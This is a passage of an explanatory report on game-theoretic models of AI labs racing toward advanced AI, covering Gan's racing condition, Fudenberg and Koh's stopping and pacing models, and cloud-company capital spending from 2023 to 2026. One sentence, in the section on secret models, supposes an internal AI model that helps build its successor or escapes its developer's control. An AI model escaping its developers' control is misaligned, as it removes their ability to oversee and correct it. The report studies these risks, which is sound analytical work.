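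The lab's total gain from finishing early is 2.75%. The lab causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the hazard by V, the lab's own early finish adds only V/3. The lab is indifferent when V/3 equals 2.75%, so V is 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

For N labs, let r be the monthly discount rate and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. Let κ (kappa) measure how much a head start helps, so that each month ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. The gain and the cost balance when

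V / N = r + κ(N − 1)π / N

Multiplying by N gives Gan's racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if V is at least 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%.

Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so no lab gains a head start, and the industry takes the whole hazard into account. Delay is then worthwhile if a month of it saves at least r, or 0.25%. The table shows both cases and the two in between, where Gan removes only one of the reasons for racing. The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

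| | Hazard a month must save | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule almost stops capability research, and the takeoff still ends within six years because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, labs would put 7.7% of their compute into research and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%. In both cases the rule maximises the labs' own expected value, which excludes the effect on customers who would have to wait for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the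 labs.

### Inputs, not estimates

All of these numbers describe an illustrative scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half of their compute to capability research, then sets κ to the value that makes them choose to do so. The model therefore calculates how much a common rule would change an assumed pace of racing, but does not predict that pace.

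At the chosen κ, a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win the market 55% of the time. Nobody has measured this probability for AI, and it could be much lower if customers switch easily to whichever model is best. Halving κ would cut research to 8% of compute and the probability of catastrophe to 49%.

With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the assumed 50% research share an equilibrium, because each month of exposure to dangerous systems carries so much risk that labs avoid more of it by rushing through. If Gan instead keeps κ at 7.5%, labs in a 9-month or 12-month takeoff put the full 95% of compute available to them into research.

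### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Labs race in this model because they want to win the market and because they bear only part of the hazard they add. Competition for the market accounts for 7.5 of the 8 percentage points (94%) by which the racing hurdle exceeds the hurdle under the common rule. This share is not very informative because Gan chose κ to fill whatever gap the other terms left.

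The effect on the probability of catastrophe is more informative, but it depends on which cause we remove first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%. A common rule would lower it to 6%, so removing the contest accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91%. If we instead start by making each lab count all of its own hazard, the probability falls to 33%. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, and this second step accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. Gan averages the two orders and gets 65%.

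The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A head start is worth 2.5% a month to a lab, but the lab counts only a third of the hazard, so it will tolerate three times that much extra hazard to get the head start. Removing either cause shrinks the effect of the other, so saying that the contest causes 91% of the danger is misleading.

The share also falls if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. Removing the contest then achieves 69% of the reduction if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%, so the labs' failure to count all of the hazard becomes the larger cause. Below about 12%, the assumed race would occur without a contest, because impatience and the uncounted hazard are enough to push labs past 50% research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, though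 these estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the model's input.

### Two, three or four labs

In Gan's main version, each extra lab makes the others less careful. The required saving is 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. A lab with more rivals bears a smaller share of the hazard it adds and has more competitors to take the prize from.

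| Number of labs | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for capability research | 11% | 50% | 95% |
| Takeoff period | 28 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 53% | 75% | 81% |

A fifth lab would change nothing, because four labs already spend the maximum. The rise between two and four labs is steep partly because κ is set for a race of three. If Gan sets κ so that five labs choose 50% research, removing the contest first still achieves 83% of the reduction from a common rule.

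The table assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. This isolates the effect on incentives, but a new lab that trains its own dangerous models might well add to the total. Gan also tries a version in which each lab's hazard is fixed. Each lab then takes the same share of its own hazard into account however many rivals it has, and the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value as labs join. The required saving peaks at 8.3% with three labs and falls to 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Each lab becomes slightly more careful, but total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

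Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while Gan gives every new lab its own compute. Because they reach similar conclusions, the result depends less on how new labs get their chips. Gan's model has no prices, however, so it can't be used to weigh safety against what customers would pay if only two labs remained.

### If labs published everything at once

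Immediate open publication has the same effect as a common rule in Gan's model. If all three labs publish every capability finding as soon as they make it, they always have equally good models, so no lab can get ahead and the contest ends.

Publication also makes labs count all of the hazard. Suppose one lab does extra research that would have brought its own arrival forward by a month. If three labs share that research, each arrives a third of a month sooner. The lab gets a third of the usual benefit from earlier profits and adds a third of a month's hazard for the industry. It therefore compares r with V, as a regulator would, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule.

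This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that races are more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. Teams in their model learn only how far ahead a rival is, whereas labs in Gan's model receive the research itself and catch up.

Real publication would fall well short of this. A lab that releases its findings six months late keeps a six-month lead, and a lab that keeps some of them secret has a reason to speed up again. Gan also leaves out foreign labs, which could read the published work without publishing their own. The result gives no reason to expect that today's occasional release of model weights slows anyone down. (A later section covers what Gan concludes about safety audits and about one lab slowing down alone.)

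### When competition makes products safer

Competition can improve safety when accidents hurt the company that causes them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a supply chain in which one AI provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Accidents damage an agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training, and the agencies then compete for customers.

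The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others. With five agencies and a substitutability of 0.5 between their services (on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cut in one agency's accident costs raises its own profit by 2.3 times as much as it raises the industry's. If the cost of accidents halves whenever the amount of safety data doubles, each agency gathers about 50% more data than the five would choose together. The wish to take business from rivals makes labs more careful in this model, whereas in Gan's it makes them go faster.

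Even in this model, more competition does not always increase safety, because it also reduces the agencies' profits and, with them, the money a safer chatbot can earn. When the agencies do the last part of the safety training themselves, adding another competitor lowers total safety.

The provider, which corresponds to a frontier lab, may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every customer, but it receives only part of that benefit because it has to bargain over fees. Tsoy suggests that having several providers would lower the fees without changing how much they invest in safety, as long as customers find it hard to switch. That extension does not include a race between the providers, so it does not contradict Gan.

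Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce, so the models apply to different kinds of harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread widely, come late or are hard to trace. A rude chatbot offends particular users immediately, and they know which company runs it, so that company can lose customers within days. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable while the same companies neglect the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt their rivals as much as themselves.

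### What the companies cannot choose

None of these models explains how much companies spend on compute. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide resources they already have. In Tan's, players pay a fixed cost and choose only when to deploy. In Tsoy's, companies decide how much to spend on safety, but speed plays no part. In Gan's, labs receive compute that doubles every six months, whatever they do.

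In Gan's model, labs would not want more compute as long as they use less than the maximum for research. Progress depends on the research share multiplied by total compute, while learning about safety depends only on the 5% share. If every lab's compute doubled, each would halve its research share and use the rest to serve customers, and neither the takeoff period nor the risk would change. Extra compute would speed up the race only if there were four or more labs, because they would already be devoting all they can to research. Labs don't want more compute partly because the model leaves out revenue from customers. If serving customers earned money, labs would lose revenue by moving compute to research, and so would have a reason to buy more.

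If the companies in the three-firm example could also choose their total spending, each might compete for the 0.79 difference between winning and losing, even though the AGI itself is worth −0.03 to the winner. In an all-pay auction, equal firms would together spend that whole prize on average, and they would also bear the expected loss from catastrophe. But higher spending might change how firms divide their money between speed and safety, so adding the auction's result to these models would not be reliable.

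## Fudenberg and Koh on when rivals stop

On 20 January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shared a stage in Davos. Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might help society get AI right, but it would require coordination. Amodei said he would like more time too, but it was difficult to enforce a deal in which "they slow down and we slow down". On another panel that week, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

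Amodei used "they" to mean geopolitical adversaries. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he adds that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out". Sources disagree about who said that more time would be "better for the world". The transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, attributes the words to Hassabis, while Transformer and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute them to Amodei.

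A company gives up nothing by making such a statement, but it could consistently want to stop if its rivals stop and to continue if they continue. Drew Fudenberg, who with Jean Tirole built the 1986 exit model described earlier, has since written two papers with Andrew Koh on companies in this position.

### How far two firms go

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that advance a technology at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard rate depends only on the more advanced firm's level. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

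Suppose the two firms are level, and one of them considers going a little further while its rival stays where it is. Going further raises all its later profits by some percentage but might destroy them all. It is worthwhile as long as

percentage gain in profit per year of progress > hazard rate

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes beyond the level at which the two sides become equal. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. If it stopped below that level, its rival would carry on alone.

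The model also sets a floor on how far the last firm to stop will go. That firm always goes at least as far as a monopolist would, meaning a firm whose rival never got beyond the starting level. This is because a more advanced rival makes further progress more valuable.

One of the paper's examples combines this rule with a contest success function. Let x₁ and x₂ be the firms' levels, measured in years of development. The first firm's profit is proportional to

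e^(βx₁) × e^(γx₁) / (e^(γx₁) + e^(γx₂))

The first factor is a prize that grows with the firm's own technology, and the rest is its share of that prize. When the firms are level, another year of progress raises profit at a rate of β + γ/2. The β comes from the larger prize and the γ/2 from taking business from the rival. If the hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ, the ceiling is at

x = ln((β + γ/2) / λ₀) / κ

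With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, values from Fudenberg and Koh's charts, the ceiling is at 3.5 years. By then the hazard rate has reached 80% a year, and the chance that a disaster has happened is 78%. The monopolist would stop after 1.9 years, with a 44% chance of disaster. Equilibria can lie anywhere between these two times, but if one firm has the role of stopping first, at these values both firms stop at the ceiling.

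This result is more hopeful than Tan's, in which each side deploys because it expects the other to. Here a firm can change its rival's plans by visibly stopping. But this may achieve little, since the firms in the example stop only after a disaster has become likely.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Because a lab cannot immediately prove that it has halted its research, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Their example uses a technology already past the ceiling. In it, a year of progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25%. The hazard rate is 100% a year, so a disaster happens after one year on average, and the discount rate is 10%.

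If the average delay is one year, their formulas give these values, in multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

- If both firms stop now, each gets 10.
- If both race forever, each gets 1.2.
- A firm that stops first, while its rival races on until the news arrives, gets 4.7.
- A firm that races on beside a rival that has already stopped, and stops when it finds out, gets 6.9.

Each firm therefore wants to stop second, which makes this a war of attrition. The last firm to quit wins only the lead it builds up before it notices that its rival has stopped, whereas in the version where only money is at stake, it wins a market.

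Faster news shrinks that lead but doesn't change the cost of both firms continuing to race, so neither holds out for long. If the average delay in the example is one day, the firms overshoot the ceiling by less than 16 days on average in every equilibrium.

Very slow news can prevent any stop at all. A firm that stops first then loses ground for years while the danger continues. If the average delay is longer than

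(λ − α + β) / (r × α)

where λ is the hazard rate, r is the discount rate, and α and β are now the effects of a firm's own and its rival's progress on its profit, then racing forever is an equilibrium and disaster is certain. In the example this comes to 15 years. No lab could hide a halt for that long, so at these values slow news alone would not cause an endless race. With a discount rate of 50%, however, the limit falls to three years. A higher hazard makes cooperation easier, because it reduces the value of racing forever by more than the value of stopping first.

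### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that if it stopped and its rival found out, the rival would stop too. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops. A company that saw no danger would behave the same way. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Two rational firms can end the race in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed moment, but each must then resist the temptation to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Going first usually requires more trust when news is slow, which creates three zones. With an average delay of three years, the example gives these results.

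- Below 7.5% trust, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between 7.5% and 24%, rational firms can stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- Above 24%, going first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise race on until it hears the news, so certain racing is no longer an equilibrium. The chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit that falls quickly as trust rises. At 50% trust, it is 10%.

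These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever.

Faster news can do harm before it does good. The table shows each plan's value, again in multiples of current annual profit, to a firm that believes there is an 8.3% chance its rival is rational.

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | 3 years | 1 year | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
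| Stop now, when a rational rival also stops now | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Wait for proof, when a rational rival stops now | 1.46 | 1.65 | 1.87 |
| Stop first, when a rational rival follows on hearing the news | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.43 |
| Race forever, when the rival does the same | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

With a delay of three years, waiting for proof is slightly worse than stopping, so the firms can stop together. With a delay of one year, proof comes soon enough that each firm would wait for it, so the joint stop fails. Because going first is also still worse than racing, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a delay of one month, going first is better than racing forever, so the race need not end in disaster, although the chance that two rational firms never stop could still be as high as 38%. At this level of trust, the joint stop fails when the delay is shorter than about 28 months, and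 going first becomes worthwhile only when it is shorter than about 7 months.

This is a weak argument against transparency, because in the example faster news has this harmful effect only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. With more trust, going first becomes worthwhile before the joint stop fails. If trust is below 4.7%, even instant news cannot prevent an endless race.

In Levin's war of attrition over money, a firm facing a rival that might never quit leaves early to save money. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, leaving does not protect a firm from a disaster its rival causes, so it might as well keep earning while it can. This fits Amodei's distinction between China and Hassabis, whose company he expected to be able to reach an understanding with.

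### If the danger remains after a stop

The results so far depend on the assumption that all danger ends when both firms stop. This assumption fits danger from creating new systems, but not danger from running existing ones.

Fudenberg and Koh sketch what happens if the hazard stays at the level it had reached when the firms stopped. A firm then bears that hazard whether it stops or not, so only a further increase discourages it. The ceiling is now where the percentage gain in profit equals

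growth of the hazard per year / (discount rate + hazard)

In the 3.5-year example, the hazard grows at 40% a year, so this fraction is always below 0.4. The gain from further progress is 0.8, so there is no ceiling, and neither of two tied firms would ever stop, even if the other did. Adding the same amount to the hazard at every level gives firms even less reason to stop, because firms that are already likely to lose everything have less to protect.

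### Slowing down instead of stopping

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change speed, pause and restart at any time. The paper was published in September, the month Amodei called on the industry to pace AI development. In the model, safety research advances a threshold at a steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm is above it, the risk continues, even during a pause, until safety research catches up. As before, a disaster ends both firms' profits.

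In this paper, racing means always developing at top speed. Pacing means two firms at the threshold advance together at the speed of safety research. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it.

The unit of time in the paper's main example is arbitrary. If it is a decade, the discount rate is 30% a year, and a year of top-speed progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10%. Safety research moves at half of top speed. The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

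If both firms race instead of pacing, they gain an extra half-year of progress every year, which raises their profit growth by half the difference between 20% and 10%, or 5 percentage points. If the effective hazard is below 5%, both prefer racing, and they cannot sustain pacing. A firm that slows to the speed of safety research while its rival keeps racing gives up half of 20%, or 10 percentage points of growth. If the hazard is above 10%, slowing down is still worthwhile, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In general, if g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α.

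| Effective hazard in the example | Below 5% a year | 5% to 10% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is an equilibrium | yes | yes | no |
| Pacing is an equilibrium | no | yes | yes |

The middle region is closest to what Hassabis and Amodei described. Suppose the effective hazard is 9%, and one firm is at the threshold with a one-year lead. If it slows to the speed of safety research, its rival catches up after two years. Slowing down is worth 3.70 years of the leader's current profit if both firms then pace, but 3.40 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing. Racing from the start is worth 3.45. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

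Firms can keep pacing without a contract because a firm that starts racing can expect its rival to race too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for a wide range of profit functions and hazards that are not too high, a threat to race forever after any breach sustains permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer permanent pacing to racing.

Firms also have to start early enough. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 9%, two firms that are level with each other will pause only if safety research needs less than about 15 months to catch up. If it needs longer, pausing would mean bearing the risk and giving up growth for too long, so they race on even under the pacing strategy.

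Racing is also dangerous in the racing-only region. At a constant hazard of 4%, the chance of a disaster within 20 years of racing is 55%. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society.

### Faster safety research, patience and hidden models

Faster safety research favours pacing because firms give up less by matching its speed. If safety research moved at 90% of top speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 1% and 2%, and a constant hazard of 9% would rule out permanent racing. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even if safety research is almost as fast as development.

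If the hazard grows during a race, more patient firms are also more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the dangerous later years. Patience does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm deploys each model only after a fixed lag, and its rival cannot see the model before then. A firm that secretly starts racing builds up a lead throughout the lag and keeps it even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. With a constant hazard of 9%, firms in the example can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about six years. At 6%, just above the lower cutoff, the longest lag is about ten months. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing with any lag, because each would hold back even if its rival raced.

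Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an evaluator who works inside the company. This is consistent with the finding that faster news can hurt, because that happens only when a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop. In this version of the model, both firms are known to be rational, and inspection reveals a breach instead of confirming a stop.

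The paper's treatment of secret models is its least realistic part, because it assumes that a model earns money and creates danger only once a firm deploys it. An internal model that helps to build its successor, or escapes its developer's control, could be dangerous long before deployment. A rival could then suffer the disaster before learning that a race had begun.

### Testing the assumptions

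Both papers are theoretical, and nobody has measured their hazards or profit effects for real labs. The 3.5-year example still shows which assumptions matter most. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the same stopping rule.

| Change to the example | Ceiling, in years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 78% |
| Progress does not affect market shares | 1.0 | 22% |
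| Five equal firms instead of two | 4.3 | 89% |
| A disaster halves profits and ends the race | 5.2 | 97% |
| Racing costs twice a firm's annual profit each year | 2.7 | 63% |

Fudenberg and Koh explain that the ceiling also applies to more than two firms if all of them see every stop immediately, because each stop leads to the next. But a firm with more rivals can win more business from them, so the ceiling is higher. It is also harder to trust that every rival will stop. If each of four rivals is independently 90% likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is 66%.

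The assumption that a disaster ends all profits makes the firms more careful. A serious accident might instead lead to lawsuits, new rules or a temporary shutdown. The surviving companies could then still make money, so firms would accept more risk. But owners and staff who feared for their lives would have more to lose than profits, which would lower the ceiling.

Firms in both models always earn a profit, even after they stop. A lab that depends on new investment might not, because investors who paid for growth could refuse to support a company that had promised to stop, even if its existing AI models sold well.

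### What is missing about capital spending

Development has no direct cost in either paper, so a firm saves no money by slowing down. A real lab could save part of its research budget if it stopped training new models, and this saving would make it stop sooner, as the last row of the table shows. Data centres already built and contracts that a lab cannot cancel would reduce this saving, so they could prolong a dangerous race just as they prolong a war of attrition over money.

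Neither paper can be used to predict how much labs will spend or how much of the prize they will waste. In their models, every firm has the same fixed top speed, but much of the labs' capital spending is an attempt to raise that speed.

The second model does suggest what might happen if they succeeded. Suppose extra compute doubled both firms' top speed, while safety research advanced no faster than before. Each year of racing would then put the firms further ahead of safety research by one and a half years of progress at the old top speed, instead of half a year. The cutoffs in the example would triple, from 5% and 10% to 15% and 30%. At a constant hazard of 9%, the firms could previously have agreed to pace, but now they could only race. If the same spending also doubled the speed of safety research, the cutoffs would only double, to 10% and 20%, but the firms still could not agree to pace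 at 9%.

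## The spending record of the cloud companies and labs, 2023 to 2026

Most of the race models above fix the companies' resources or speed in advance, but real companies have chosen to spend more every year. The four large cloud companies spent about $150 billion on capex in 2023 and plan to spend almost five times as much in 2026. Bids in an all-pay auction would grow like this if winning became more valuable to everyone, but so would ordinary investment if customers wanted much more computing power.

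### Capex by company

The table gives capex in billions of dollars. The annual figures come from company filings, such as Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026), and the last two columns come from Fitzgerald. Microsoft's figures are for calendar years and include finance leases (long leases that count as purchases). Amazon's include them only in the quarterly column.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | July to September 2026 | Plan for 2026 |
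|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48 | 78 | 128 | 79 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 51 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 45 | 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 35 | 135–145 |
| Total (before rounding) | 150 | 245 | 410 | 210 | 720–740 |

Spending grew by 64% in 2024 and 67% in 2025, and the middle of the range for 2026 implies another 78%. The totals include some spending outside AI, such as Amazon's on robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

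The companies also raised their spending plans during the year. In January the four plans added up to about $640 billion, including Fitzgerald's own estimate for Microsoft, and by July they had reached $720 billion to $745 billion. In October Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it.

Forecasts for 2027 are higher still. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, puts Alphabet's expected capex at $300 billion. The research firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, expects the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

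### Cash, cloud revenue and orders

Free cash flow is the cash a business earns minus its capex. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon (−$33.5 billion), Alphabet (−$9.1 billion) and Meta (−$2.1 billion), and positive at Microsoft ($18.6 billion), according to 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. The four companies' combined free cash flow for the year to September was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell fastest, from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025 and −$42.4 billion in the year to September 2026.

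Alphabet now funds part of its construction by selling shares and debt. It raised $84.8 billion from share sales in June. In the third quarter it sold another $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, and bought back no stock, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Its capital spending that quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow. That ratio somewhat overstates the strain, because a European fine of $5.2 billion and a growing stock of unsold AI chips also used cash.

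Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% on 29 October, the day after it published these results. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) calls it the worst trading day in the company's history. Search revenue had grown by 12% when analysts expected 15%, which revived investors' fear that AI chatbots are taking Google's users. Investors also objected that the company was paying for AI with shareholders' money. The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, described the problem as "how do we pay for it" rather than "nobody wants it". Microsoft's shares rose that week, although it also plans to spend $170 billion. Investors therefore seem to have reacted less to the spending itself than to how each company pays for it and what else is going wrong there.

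Cloud revenue is growing quickly at all three companies that sell computing capacity. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. Backlog is the value of signed contracts for services the company has not yet delivered.

| | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Growth in a year | Operating profit | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 | 578 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48% | not published | 677 |
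| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 | 568 |

The backlogs are not quite comparable because Microsoft's covers all its commercial contracts, including office software, and Alphabet's covers the whole company. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives Amazon's figure and reports that it more than doubled in a year. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026) reports that Microsoft's backlog grew by 73%.

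Together the three businesses earned $110 billion in revenue in the quarter, 56% more than a year before. Their owners' capex rose by about 84% over the same period. Spending always rises first when a company builds ahead of demand, so the gap is not alarming in itself, but revenue has to catch up eventually.

### What the labs have promised to pay

OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the capex figures because they rent their compute, so their bids are in their contracts. Sean reported that Anthropic's prospectus lists $276 billion in commitments to the three big clouds, and Bloomberg put its deal with SpaceX at nearly $45 billion. Global Data Center Hub contrasted commitments of this size with Anthropic's own capex of $482 million. Forlini's figure of up to $567 billion covers everything Anthropic plans to spend on compute. AIStockWire examined contracts worth $1.57 trillion and attributed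 89% of that value, about $1.4 trillion, to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Neither lab can pay such sums from its current business alone, so both depend on future customers and on investors, whose confidence has grown quickly. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a polemic against the labs' business model.

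The accounts of the labs' suppliers give only unreliable hints of how the labs are doing. Amazon (2026) recorded $53.4 billion of other income in the second quarter, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, which was more than three times AWS's operating profit that quarter. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI cost it $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and brought in about $0.2 billion a year later, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). A stake can gain value on paper because a new investor pays more for the lab's shares, so these gains don't prove that either lab makes money.

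### Can a loser rent out its capacity?

At the moment, a cloud company that falls behind in AI would clearly still get something for its spending, unlike the loser of an all-pay auction. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers had reserved AWS capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027. If Amazon's own models fell far behind, it could rent the same chips to whoever had overtaken it, much as xAI leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

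Amazon sells access to competing models through its Bedrock service. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, reports Jassy's forecast that six to eight models will be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two or three years. Amazon has an interest in saying so because it sells Bedrock. But if Jassy is right, no single lab will win, and a cloud company can fill its data centres without owning a leading model.

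Google used to offer its TPU chips to customers only for rent in its own data centres, but now also sells them as complete systems. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, quotes the company calling these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth.

Meta is more exposed because it has no large cloud business. It has also agreed to fund 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and to rent them from 2028 and 2029. If its models failed, Meta could probably find tenants for the buildings in today's market, but it would have to build a rental business first.

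All these ways out depend on the shortage and would narrow if demand collapsed. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, a draft paper from October 2025, argues that chips are a particularly bad asset to be left with because their useful life is only one to three years. A surplus would be nearly worthless before anyone found a use for it. After the telecoms crash of 2001, by contrast, new companies could buy unused cables cheaply and use them for decades. About three quarters of Microsoft's latest quarterly capex went on short-lived assets such as chips.

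Alphabet has also taken on some of other companies' risk. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Alphabet must pay if the tenants cannot. The guarantees cost almost nothing in a boom, but they would become expensive just when Alphabet's own capacity was hardest to rent out.

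The assumption that bids are lost therefore fits the labs better than the cloud companies. A lab might be able to transfer its contracted capacity to another company, but the cloud company that owns the building can find a new tenant more easily.

### Rivals or orders

If companies spend to meet demand, their budgets should follow their own customers' orders. The three cloud companies' backlogs total about $1.8 trillion, or roughly three years of their capex at the 2026 rate. This is strong evidence against the idea that they are building without customers.

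Customer orders don't explain all of the spending, though. Alphabet has promised to buy $924 billion of chips, servers, electricity and other things, $357 billion more than customers have promised to buy from it. Some of the purchases are for Search or video rights, so not all of the difference is a bet on AI. Microsoft's new commercial bookings were 12% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier, when a very large Azure order had raised the figure, but the company still expects to spend more in the fourth quarter.

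Meta is the clearest exception, since it plans to spend about $140 billion without a comparable cloud backlog. It can cite better targeted advertising, which raises its revenue. It also spends heavily on its AI system, Muse, which it expects to become profitable only after running costs fall.

A larger difficulty is that many of the orders come from the contestants themselves. A cloud company counts a contract with OpenAI as demand, but OpenAI may be buying because Anthropic has just done the same. The contest is then among the labs, and the cloud companies pass the spending on to chip makers and builders. AIStockWire's figure of 89% suggests that much of the spending follows this route. Alphabet's backlog even includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

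Grogan goes further, arguing that cloud companies want the labs to spend more on compute than they need to. An ordinary investor would press a lab to save money, but a cloud company that owns shares in the lab earns revenue when the lab buys compute. Grogan adds that high spending then helps justify a higher valuation at the next fundraising. The incentive is real, but Anthropic buys from three competing clouds, so each investor collects only part of what Anthropic spends. A supplier with more customers than it can serve also gains little by persuading one of them to buy too much.

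Executives' statements support both readings. Jassy told investors that customers were "gobbling" up new capacity, and also that Amazon had to invest to stay ahead. The timing of the budget increases doesn't show which reading is right either. All four companies raised their planned spending between January and July, which they would have done whether they were reacting to each other or all receiving more orders.

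### Are profits being competed away?

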